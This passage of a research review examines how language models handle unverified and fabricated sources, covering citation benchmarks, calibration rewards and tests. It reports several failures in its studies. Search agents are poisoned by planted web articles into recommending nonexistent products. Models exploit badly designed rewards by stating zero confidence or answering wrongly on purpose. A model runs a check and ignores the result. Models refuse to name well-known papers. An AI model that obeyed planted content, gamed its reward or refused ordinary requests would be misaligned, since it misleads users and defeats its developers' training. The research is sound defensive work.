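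After ten rounds, the researchers asked the five agents for recommendations, such as a product in the category under discussion. The agents answered once from what they had already seen and once after searching again. These are the rates at which some of the models recommended the nonexistent thing:

| Model | From earlier evidence | After searching again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
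| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 72.6% |

Across all ten models, searching again reduced the rate by only 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The agents still had their earlier evidence, and the web still contained the planted articles and those written by other agents.

In tests with one small model, Qwen3-8B, new evidence reduced agents' acceptance of the claims more than a reminder to think independently and assess information before relying on it. When nobody intervened, 84.4% of agents accepted the claims. The reminder reduced this only to 79.7%, while adding one article that refuted each claim reduced it to 57.1%, and sending every agent a correction reduced it to 27.8%.

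Every claim in this experiment was false, so, as with FalseCite, the results don't show whether the same agents would wrongly reject a real new product.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that search the web to recommend products. When false pages supported each other, the agents checked about as often as they did when the deception was simpler, but their checks changed the recommendation less often. A model should therefore look for a different kind of source, such as a shop that stocks the product, a regulator's register or an independent laboratory test. If it finds only pages that could all come from the seller, it can say, "I found several articles praising this wristband, but no independent review and no shop that sells it."

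### References from memory

When a user asks a model without a search tool for a reference, the model itself is the unverified source. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model.

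Accuracy was much lower than the best fabrication rates might suggest. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Every detail correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 14.9% |

Most mistakes in references to real papers were in the authors' names. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the full list of authors only 52%. Typically the first author was right and the model invented the others. So a title and year from a model's memory are usually more useful for finding a paper than the list of co-authors.

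Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer in 52.1% of responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, both explaining that they couldn't supply reliable details. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate because it declined to give a reference for some passages. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. Opus 4.8 therefore seems to have been more cautious but not more reliable when it answered. Its caution may still have been sensible, because 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, and some of them may have had no suitable paper.

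A model can give something between a full reference and a refusal. Suppose a user asks for the original paper on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overtrusting | Kruger, J., Dunning, D. and Ehrlinger, J. (1999), "Unskilled and Unaware of It", *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. |
| Calibrated | It's "Unskilled and Unaware of It" by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, from 1999. I'm confident about that because the paper is so well known, but look up the volume and page numbers before you cite it. Later papers argue that the effect is partly a statistical artefact. I don't remember their details well enough to cite them, but searching for "Dunning–Kruger regression to the mean" should find some. |
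| Oversceptical | I can't provide references, because language models sometimes make them up. |

The first answer names a real paper but adds a third author, the typical mistake in the biomedical test. The calibrated answer is confident about a famous paper and gives search terms for the lesser-known ones.

Such warnings matter because a citation makes an answer look better supported, even when the source has nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and the citations were either relevant web pages or random pages from other people's questions.

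People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (just under 10%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

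People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so the experiment doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. But it suggests that few users will discover an invented reference themselves, so a model should put any warning next to the reference it applies to.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's, which it uses in training, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants instead of setting strict rules. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, places honesty, as part of being ethical, above helpfulness when the two conflict, but it also rejects help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". A summary by hugobowne, also called *Claude's Constitution*, lists calibration among the constitution's standards of honesty and quotes a passage that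 treats excessive caution as being as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. By these standards, a model fails if it invents a reference or if it refuses to name a famous paper.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is closer to a rulebook. As thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranks instructions by where they come from, with OpenAI at the top and untrusted text at the bottom. It also has rules against lying and factual errors, and a rule called "Express uncertainty". This last rule is a guideline, and OpenAI's later *Model Spec* (2025) still allows guidelines to be customised. So a company that builds on OpenAI's models could presumably ask them to give fewer caveats, but not to lie.

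The first version of the *Model Spec*, from 2024 and quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also requires a model to assume that quoted text, attached files and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information. If a web page says "recommend this wristband", the model shouldn't obey. Anthropic's constitution takes the same approach to instructions in documents and search results.

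That rule covers which instructions to follow, not which claims to believe. Search results from a medical journal and an anonymous blog have equally little authority to give a model orders, but the journal is usually much better evidence about a drug. A model that took "untrusted" to mean "probably false" would doubt everything it retrieved.

### Do constant caveats make answers useless?

Putting a caveat on every reference would not help users decide which ones to doubt. If a model summarised a typical published paper and added "I have not verified this source" to each reference, more than 99% of the warnings would be on real works. Users would presumably soon stop reading the warnings, including any on a reference that doesn't exist.

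This argument is good against automatic caveats but much weaker against specific ones. Models fabricate references from memory often enough that a warning is useful, and a surprising figure in a medical answer may deserve one even when the risk is small. A caveat is worth including if it could change what the user does. For example, a warning about page numbers helps someone writing a bibliography, but someone merely curious about the Dunning–Kruger effect doesn't need it.

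In some settings, models give far too few warnings. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) examined 1,154 answers in which false web pages had led a model to name a fake brand. Of these answers, 99.0% listed the brand as a recommendation, and only 0.9% contained any of the warning words the study searched for.

If a model adds caveats to only some references, a user may assume that it has checked the others. The model can avoid this by describing its checks once for the whole list: "I opened the first six papers. The last two are from memory, so they need checking before you use them."

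## How can models be trained to weigh unverified sources well?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 trained models to admit uncertainty and to state their confidence more accurately, and in the best of them the models' answers became little or no less accurate. Other experiments trained models to discount repetition or to rely on a source's track record. None of these experiments used fabricated citations, so they suggest methods worth trying but don't show that any method solves this problem.

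### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models make things up partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. A benchmark usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

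On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

The same incentive exists in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if only right answers are rewarded, the model does best by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. So a model asked to recall a reference scores higher on average by writing a plausible one than by admitting that it can't remember.

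### When an answer is worth giving

One remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns this much on average:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

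If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer, while a model that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint that proposes stating this scoring rule in a test's instructions, misprints the 3-point penalty as 2.

Suppose a user asks whether an unfamiliar reference is real. If it comes from a published paper, and 99.8% of such references are real, answering "yes" earns 0.992 points on average. If it comes from a chatbot that invents 35% of its references, "yes" loses 0.40 points on average, so the model should say it can't tell. The rule deducts the same number of points for calling a real paper fake as for calling a fake paper real.

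Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a simple safeguard, in which each model answered a question twice and kept its first answer only if it judged the two consistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

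With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is therefore not enough, because the model also needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gave. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but their model made about as many errors at a strict threshold as at a lenient one.

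He and colleagues blame the way the training algorithm scales rewards. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward for those answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was one point or nine. Because the scaling removes the size of the penalty, the model has little chance to learn that some mistakes are penalized more than others.

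The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, so that a few huge penalties didn't dominate. After this training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a four-billion-weight model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

The model responded to the threshold, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy got only 81%. The experiment shows that training can teach a model when to abstain. Its eight benchmarks covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so it doesn't show whether training can also teach a model when to doubt a citation.

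### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstaining throws away information, because "this is probably real, but I can't confirm it" tells a user more than "I don't know". Developers can instead have the model state a probability and reward it for being accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

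Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. In general, a model that honestly states a probability of *p* scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on questions that came with supporting paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn to be less confident when evidence was missing. This setup is fairly close to the problem of unverified sources, although the researchers only removed evidence and didn't add any that was false.

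| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The Brier term almost eliminated this error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On six other datasets, the error fell but still averaged 21 points, so stated confidence remained far from reliable.

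The reward mattered much more than the prompt. When the researchers asked the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

A small change to the reward can ruin this method. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-weight model with only the Brier term and no added reward for correct answers. Under that reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Accuracy fell to almost zero. They also found that, under badly designed rewards, a model could answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

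Keeping the point for a right answer but doubling the Brier term caused a subtler problem. An honest model then earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. On hard questions, the model therefore scores better by being wrong on purpose. On questions like those Damani and colleagues used, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. A model trained this way to assess citations might give up on obscure ones, where users need the most help.

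Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do when the evidence is insufficient. It could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or give its best guess with low confidence. For citations, a developer could avoid this choice by asking the model for two probabilities, one that the source exists and one that the claim is true, and scoring them separately.

### Scoring the change in belief

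Training should also teach a model how much to change its belief in response to a citation. A reward that checks only the direction of the change can't do this, because it treats a rise from 30% to 31% the same as a rise to 99%. In the earlier migraine example, belief should rise from 30% to 72% for a real paper and stay at 30% for a fabricated one.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 such claims, half with real papers and half with fabricated ones. One possible reward deducts a point whenever the model raises its belief after a fabricated citation. Another deducts the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The table shows how many points three models would lose on average:

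| What the model does | Points lost for believing fabrications | Points lost when scored on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% whatever the citation | 0 | 29.4 |
| Goes to 72% for every citation | 50 | 29.4 |
| Tells real from fabricated 90% of the time, and answers 72% or 30% | 5 | 22.3 |

The first reward gives a perfect score to a model that hedges on everything, placing it above a model that can tell sources apart. The second penalizes ignoring every citation exactly as much as believing every citation, and the model that can tell sources apart scores highest.

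The second reward works only if the developer knows which claims are true. One solution is an artificial world like the one Shao and colleagues built. Real questions with known answers would also work, but the model may have learned the answers in training and not need the source. Findings published after its training cutoff would avoid that problem.

### Matched training examples

A model can learn the wrong lesson if its training examples differ in several ways at once. If every fabricated citation in the training set supports a false claim, for instance, the model can learn that a fabricated citation refutes a claim. A safer method is to write several versions of each example that differ only in the source. For the migraine claim, a model that can look up references would have these targets:

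| Version | What a lookup shows | Target belief |
|---|---|---|
| Real citation | The paper exists and supports the claim | 72% |
| Fabricated citation | The paper doesn't exist | 30% |
| Misattributed citation | The paper exists but is about something else | 30% |
| No citation | There is nothing to look up | 30% |

The set should contain many claims, some true and some false, in all four versions.

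A model without a search tool needs different targets, because it often can't tell the real citation from the fabricated one. Both citations should then have the same target, based on where the reference came from. For a chatbot that invents about 35% of its references, the target is 57%. If the developer rewarded different answers for references that look alike, the model would have to guess or find an accidental clue, such as the kind of surname the developer's software tends to invent.

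Developers should also label each reference in the training set with where it came from, and match the share of fabrications to the real rate for that kind of source. If half the references are fabricated, the model may learn to treat any reference as equally likely to be real or fabricated, although only a few in a thousand are fabricated in most published collections. Developers who need more fabricated examples than that can include them and give each one less weight in training.

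The same approach could teach a model to check figures. One version of a study might report that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.3% to 76.7%. Another might give an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for that sample size. With only these two versions, the model could learn to distrust narrow intervals. A third version with eight million customers would make the narrow interval correct, so the model would have to compare the interval with the sample size.

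The fabricated material should appear in the user's message or in search results, and the developer should train the model only on its reply. Training the model to predict the fabricated documents could teach it the false claims. *Negation Neglect* found this effect even when the documents carried warnings.

### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, not to give a claim more weight just because it appeared twice. They made two copies of the model and left the first unchanged. The first copy was given two conflicting tables with their sources, and the second was given the same tables with one of them repeated. They trained the second copy to answer more like the first. A smaller part of the training kept the second copy's answers the same when nothing was repeated.

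The training examples covered newspapers and private individuals, and the tests covered government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt about credibility, so the results combine the effects of the prompt and the training:

| Test | Effect of repetition (points) | Preference for the government source without repetition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Government against a table with no source | 45.9 before, 9.6 after | 29.6 before, 21.5 after |
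| Government against social media | 33.2 before, 7.2 after | 3.4 before, 9.1 after |

The paper's headline figures, a reduction in repetition bias of up to 79.2% with at least 72.5% of the original preferences kept, both come from the first row. In the second row, the preference for the government source nearly tripled, so the method did not always preserve the original preferences. Still, the effect of repetition fell by more than three-quarters in both tests, which used types of source the model had not seen in training.

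This is good evidence that training can reduce one serious error in weighing sources. It doesn't show that the model got better at spotting fabrications, because all the sources were invented and neither answer was more likely to be true. The method also copies the original model's preferences, including any bad ones. A model that learns to ignore repetition too broadly could ignore the agreement between two laboratories that reached the same result independently, so the training set should include independent agreement as well as copies.

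Software can delete identical copies before the model sees them, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. Training is more useful for rewritten copies, which are harder to detect automatically, but the experiment didn't test those.

### Learning from a track record

*Epistemic Context Learning* trained models to use the past performance of other AI agents. In the first experiments, a model saw five past questions with answers from two other agents, then a new question with their new answers. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. Rewarding the model for correct answers raised its accuracy, but it learned to judge the new answers directly and barely used the record. A small Qwen model scored 86.5% on a mathematics test, and it still scored 81.1% when the researchers swapped the agents so that the one with the good record was now wrong.

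Next, the researchers added a reward for naming the reliable agent. Accuracy fell to 75.7% because the model used the new answers to infer which agent to name and still ignored the record.

The method that worked split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the record and named the most reliable agent. It then saw its own summary of the record with the new question and answers. With a reward for each step, accuracy on the mathematics test reached 100%.

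Results on harder questions were mixed. In one test, three of four agents gave deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model with four billion parameters scored 47.5% when trained without the record and 67.5% with the two-step method. A version with eight billion parameters improved only from 45% to 50%, still below the 52.5% it scored with no other agents. The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points.

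A developer could adapt the two steps to documents by having a model assess a journal's or website's record before it reads the new claim. That would stop a persuasive claim from influencing the assessment of its source. But the experiments involved choosing between agents, one of which was always right or at least much stronger than the rest. They didn't test documents or citations, or train a model to judge how much to trust a source that is right 70% of the time.

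Training can also make a model less likely to abandon what it already knows. Xu and colleagues report a training method that makes newly learned facts about 30% less brittle when the context is misleading. This should help a model resist false claims from impressive-looking sources. It could also make the model slower to accept corrections, so tests should include cases where the source is right and the model is wrong.

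### Source labels in pretraining

Developers could also teach a model about sources while it first learns facts. The source-aware training by Khalifa and colleagues, described earlier, could help a user trace a claim to a training document. But a model that can cite the source of a claim may still give a bad source as much weight as a good one.

A simpler option is to put each page's web address before its text. The model could then learn which sites' statements usually agree with the rest of the training data. The best evidence that this might work is the experiment on implicit meta-learning, but the effect was small and the experiment used random strings as tags instead of real web addresses.

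Web addresses are also imperfect labels because text spreads to other sites, as Chinese state media text did in the data that Waight and colleagues searched. A fabricated paper on a respected preprint server would also have a reputable address. A developer would need to test whether the labels helped the model handle fabricated papers, and whether they made it unfairly dismiss accurate pages on little-known sites.

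### Rewarding useful checks

Training cannot make a model recognise every real paper, so the model also needs to learn when to look one up. Kalai and colleagues note that models often invent references, even though authors publicise their work widely, which should make references easy to learn. They suggest that a database stores publication titles better than a neural network does.

Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. According to the 2025 preprint, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question. Rewarding a model for running checks could teach it to check everything, or to run a check and ignore the result, as GPT-5 nano did with its link checker.

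A better reward would score the final answer and subtract a small penalty for each lookup. Suppose the model outputs the probability that a reference is real and loses points according to the Brier score. If a fraction *f* of references from a given type of source are fabricated, a calibrated model that doesn't look anything up loses *f*(1 − *f*) points on average. That is about 0.002 for a reference from a published paper and 0.23 for one from a chatbot that fabricates 35% of its references. If the reward deducts 0.01 points for a conclusive lookup, checking is worthwhile only for the chatbot's reference.

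Real lookups are often inconclusive, so the training set should include genuine papers that the database lacks and fabricated papers that it lists by mistake. A model trained only with a perfect database would learn to treat a failed search as proof of fabrication, and would then reject real papers that an ordinary database lacks.

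## How can the treatment of unverified sources be tested?

None of the main existing tests covers the whole problem. Some check whether a model can tell if a reference is real, and others measure how much a source changes its answer, but hardly any do both. A model can rightly doubt a citation and still accept the claim attached to it, so a good test must measure the two separately. It must also distinguish a model that can't recognise a bad source from one that recognises it and relies on it anyway. The test also needs to include plenty of real sources, or a model could score well by doubting everything.

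### A combined design

Suppose researchers collect 200 claims, half true and half false. They write four versions of each claim: one with a real citation that supports it, one with a fabricated citation, one with a misattributed citation and one with no citation. Running every version with and without search gives 16 conditions and 1,600 prompts.

False claims with real support are the hardest to find, but published findings that larger studies later contradicted would work. For misattributed citations, researchers can use real papers on related subjects, so that a model has to read the paper to notice the problem. The search tool should return pages from a saved collection instead of the live web, so that every model sees the same evidence.

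The model gives two probabilities, one that the source exists and supports the claim and one that the claim is true. In a separate run it answers an ordinary request, such as writing a paragraph for a talk, because asking for probabilities draws attention to the source. Different comparisons then reveal different faults:

| Comparison | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation and no citation | The claim seems less likely with the fabricated citation | Doubt about the source has spread to the claim |
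| Real and fabricated citations, with search | Both raise belief equally | Poor discernment |
| Real citation and no citation, with search | The real citation doesn't raise belief | Blanket scepticism |
| Direct question and ordinary request | The model spots the fabrication only when asked | Failure to use an ability |

Pradhan and Goley ran a version of the last comparison, but they changed both the request and the number of sources. A cleaner test would change only the request.

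### Measuring the change in belief

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring changes in belief, because the same evidence moves a belief of 50% much further than a belief of 95%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this problem because, by Bayes' rule, evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds, whatever the starting belief.

In the migraine example, a real citation had a likelihood ratio of 6, so it should add ln 6, or 1.79, to the model's log odds. A model that raises its probability from 30% to 50% adds only 0.85, a little under half the right amount. A citation that the model has found to be fabricated should add nothing.

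*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* used this kind of reference answer for questions with four options. The researchers stated how often a source was right, *r*, and told the model which option it had picked. If a source that is wrong picks evenly among the wrong options, the log-odds of its answer should change by:

ln[3*r*/(1 − *r*)]

As *r* rises from 5% to 95%, the change should grow by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 in a small Qwen model and by 0.40 in a small Gemma model. Both models responded to the stated accuracy in the right direction but far too weakly, which a test that recorded only the direction would have missed.

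The researchers didn't ask the models for probabilities. They ran each question at least 200 times and counted the answers. If *k* of *n* runs gave the suggested answer, they estimated its log-odds as:

ln[(*k* + ½)/(*n* − *k* + ½)]

The halves keep the result finite when a model gives the same answer every time. Running a model this many times takes a lot of compute, and the researchers tested only models with two to four billion weights.

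Asking a model for a probability takes fewer resources, but the result depends on how the question is asked. Jhang points out that if a model starts at 100%, further support can't raise its answer, so researchers can't tell whether the support had any effect. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also reduced the measured change in belief by 13.7 points in one set-up, but had little effect on it in others. Researchers should therefore use the same question format in every condition and compare changes in belief only between tests that share that format.

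The Brier score measures how far a model's final belief is from the truth, which the change in log-odds does not show. A model can change its belief by the right amount and still end up far from the truth because its initial belief was inaccurate.

### Counting false alarms

The two basic measures of how well a model spots fabricated references are the *hit rate*, the share of fabricated references that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of real references that it flags. Suppose two models each check 100 real and 100 fabricated references. The last column shows what would happen in a collection where only one reference in 1,000 is fabricated.

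| Model | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Alarms that are correct in the test | Alarms that are correct at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tells sources apart | 90 | 5 | 95% | 1.8% |

The models have the same hit rate, so they would score equally on a test that counts only the fabrications they catch. But sensitivity (*d′*) is 0 for the first model and 2.9 for the second.

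The last column can be calculated from a hypothetical set of 100,000 references, of which 100 are fabricated. Each model flags 90 of the fabricated references. The first model also flags 89,910 real ones, and the second flags 4,995. The first model's flags are useless, because a reference it flags is no more likely to be fabricated than any other. A reference flagged by the second model is about 18 times as likely to be fabricated as one picked at random, but 98% of that model's flags are still wrong.

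For half of its alarms to be right, the second model would have to flag no more than about one real reference in 1,100. A test with 100 real references is too small to show this, because a model that wrongly flags 3% of real references still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,100 would take about 3,300 real references with no false alarms. A test set should therefore contain far more real references than fabricated ones.

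The base rate affects the Brier score too. If half the references in a test are fabricated, a model that reasonably treats fabrications as rare will score badly unless the prompt states the share. If only one in 1,000 is fabricated, a model that assigns every reference a 0.1% chance of being fabricated, without reading any of them, gets a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent. Researchers should publish that baseline next to the model's own score.

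*CiteAudit* tested models on 2,500 fake references and 3,586 real ones, and found two that behaved much like those in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% of the fakes but also flagged 94% of the real references. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged none of the real references.

On a second set, taken from actual manuscripts, the order reversed. GPT-5.2 flagged 48% of the real references and caught 78% of the fakes, while Claude flagged 26% and caught 75%. The results for these two models were clearly inconsistent across the two sets, although *CiteAudit* describes the results as consistent. A false-alarm rate measured on one collection of references may be of very little use for predicting the rate on another.

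### Answering from documents of mixed quality

*The SMeL Test* measures what models do with unreliable documents, not just whether they can identify them. Its researchers had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiratorial rambling. Each document had a web address or source label, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant pages.

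The models had three tasks, and in each the prompt told them to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer to a question, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from two such documents. The table gives error rates, which varied with the sources involved:

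| Model | Answered from an unreliable document | Failed to give the reliable figure | Used the unreliable document in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% to 100% | 10% to 34% | 20% to 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% to 71% | 3% to 29% | 5% to 67% |
| o3 | 99% to 100% | 1% to 28% | 41% to 87% |

When asked, all the models could say which sources were better, so ability was not the main problem. OpenAI's o3 usually chose the better document when two disagreed, but it often used the worse one in a summary, where nothing forced it to choose. o3 would have scored very well on a test made up only of disagreements.

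In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. The summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Together, the first two tasks partly guard against rewarding blanket scepticism, because a model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score on the first but fail every question in the second. But the reliable document is always right in the second task, so the test can't measure whether a model trusts good sources too much. The test also dates from 2025 and includes none of the current leading models.

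### Benchmarks for citation checkers

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models and agents can verify references. In the most detailed, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, assembled 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error, from invented DOIs to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. These are some of the results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

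| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms correct at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.1 caught more errors with lookups, but its flags were no more reliable. A version of Sonnet 4.6 with lookups had a false-alarm rate of 43%, compared with 13% for the plain model tested at the same time. The agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a record, and otherwise leaving it for a person to check.

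Similarly, the system in the last row first checks databases with a program, then passes only the uncertain references to Sonnet. But the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it may do worse on other references.

Changing the wording of the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but barely affected the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single rate in the table. But the ranking depends on what counts as a hallucination. Four of the 14 kinds of error involve real works with wrong details, and if flagging those counts as a false accusation, the database program alone beats the combined system.

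Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, add a third verdict for references that the evidence can't settle. Their checker, CiteTracer, caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. That set contains no real references, so it can't be used to measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags real ones. Only their two synthetic sets can be used for that, one with 2,450 references and the other with 1,000 from biomedicine.

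These benchmarks check bibliographic details, not whether a paper supports a claim. The next table sets them beside the main tests of how sources affect answers:

| Test | What it varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorityBench (Khurana and colleagues) | True and false claims; real, fabricated and absent citations | Search; real citations that reliably support the claim |
| Learn2Discern (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | An outlet's reliability and popularity; the size of the error | Fabricated sources; answers that aren't numbers |
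| Pradhan and Goley | Sound and unsound methods and statistics | Whether the claim is true; looking anything up |
| *The SMeL Test* | The type of document; the task | Good sources that are wrong |
| HALLMARK (Kim and colleagues) | The kind of error; the date; database access | The claim |
| *CiteAudit* | Real and fake references; which detail is wrong | The claim |
| CiteTracer's benchmark | The kind of error; how certain the verdict can be | The claim |

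### When the grading is wrong

Automated judges can mistake justified caution for an error. AuthorityBench's judge gave each reply a single label, so it could have counted doubt about a source as denial of a claim. When two documents disagree, *The SMeL Test* marks an answer wrong if it says "I don't know" or gives both figures.

This changes how we should read its results for real news articles into which the researchers had inserted conflicting details. On short questions about those details, the error rate was 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, 29% for GPT-4o and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it apparently gave a wrong answer in only about 2% of cases. Declining to answer may still have been a mistake, since Gemini had enough information to identify Reuters as the better source, but a user would much rather get no answer than a false one.

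Tests would be better if they graded the source and the claim separately and allowed a verdict of "unresolved". *PseudoBench* (2026), which tests research agents on pseudoscience, instructs its judge not to flag a reference when the evidence is inconclusive. This avoids flagging real but obscure works, but it also misses some fabrications. Before using any judge, researchers should try it on hand-written replies, including some that reject the source and accept the claim.

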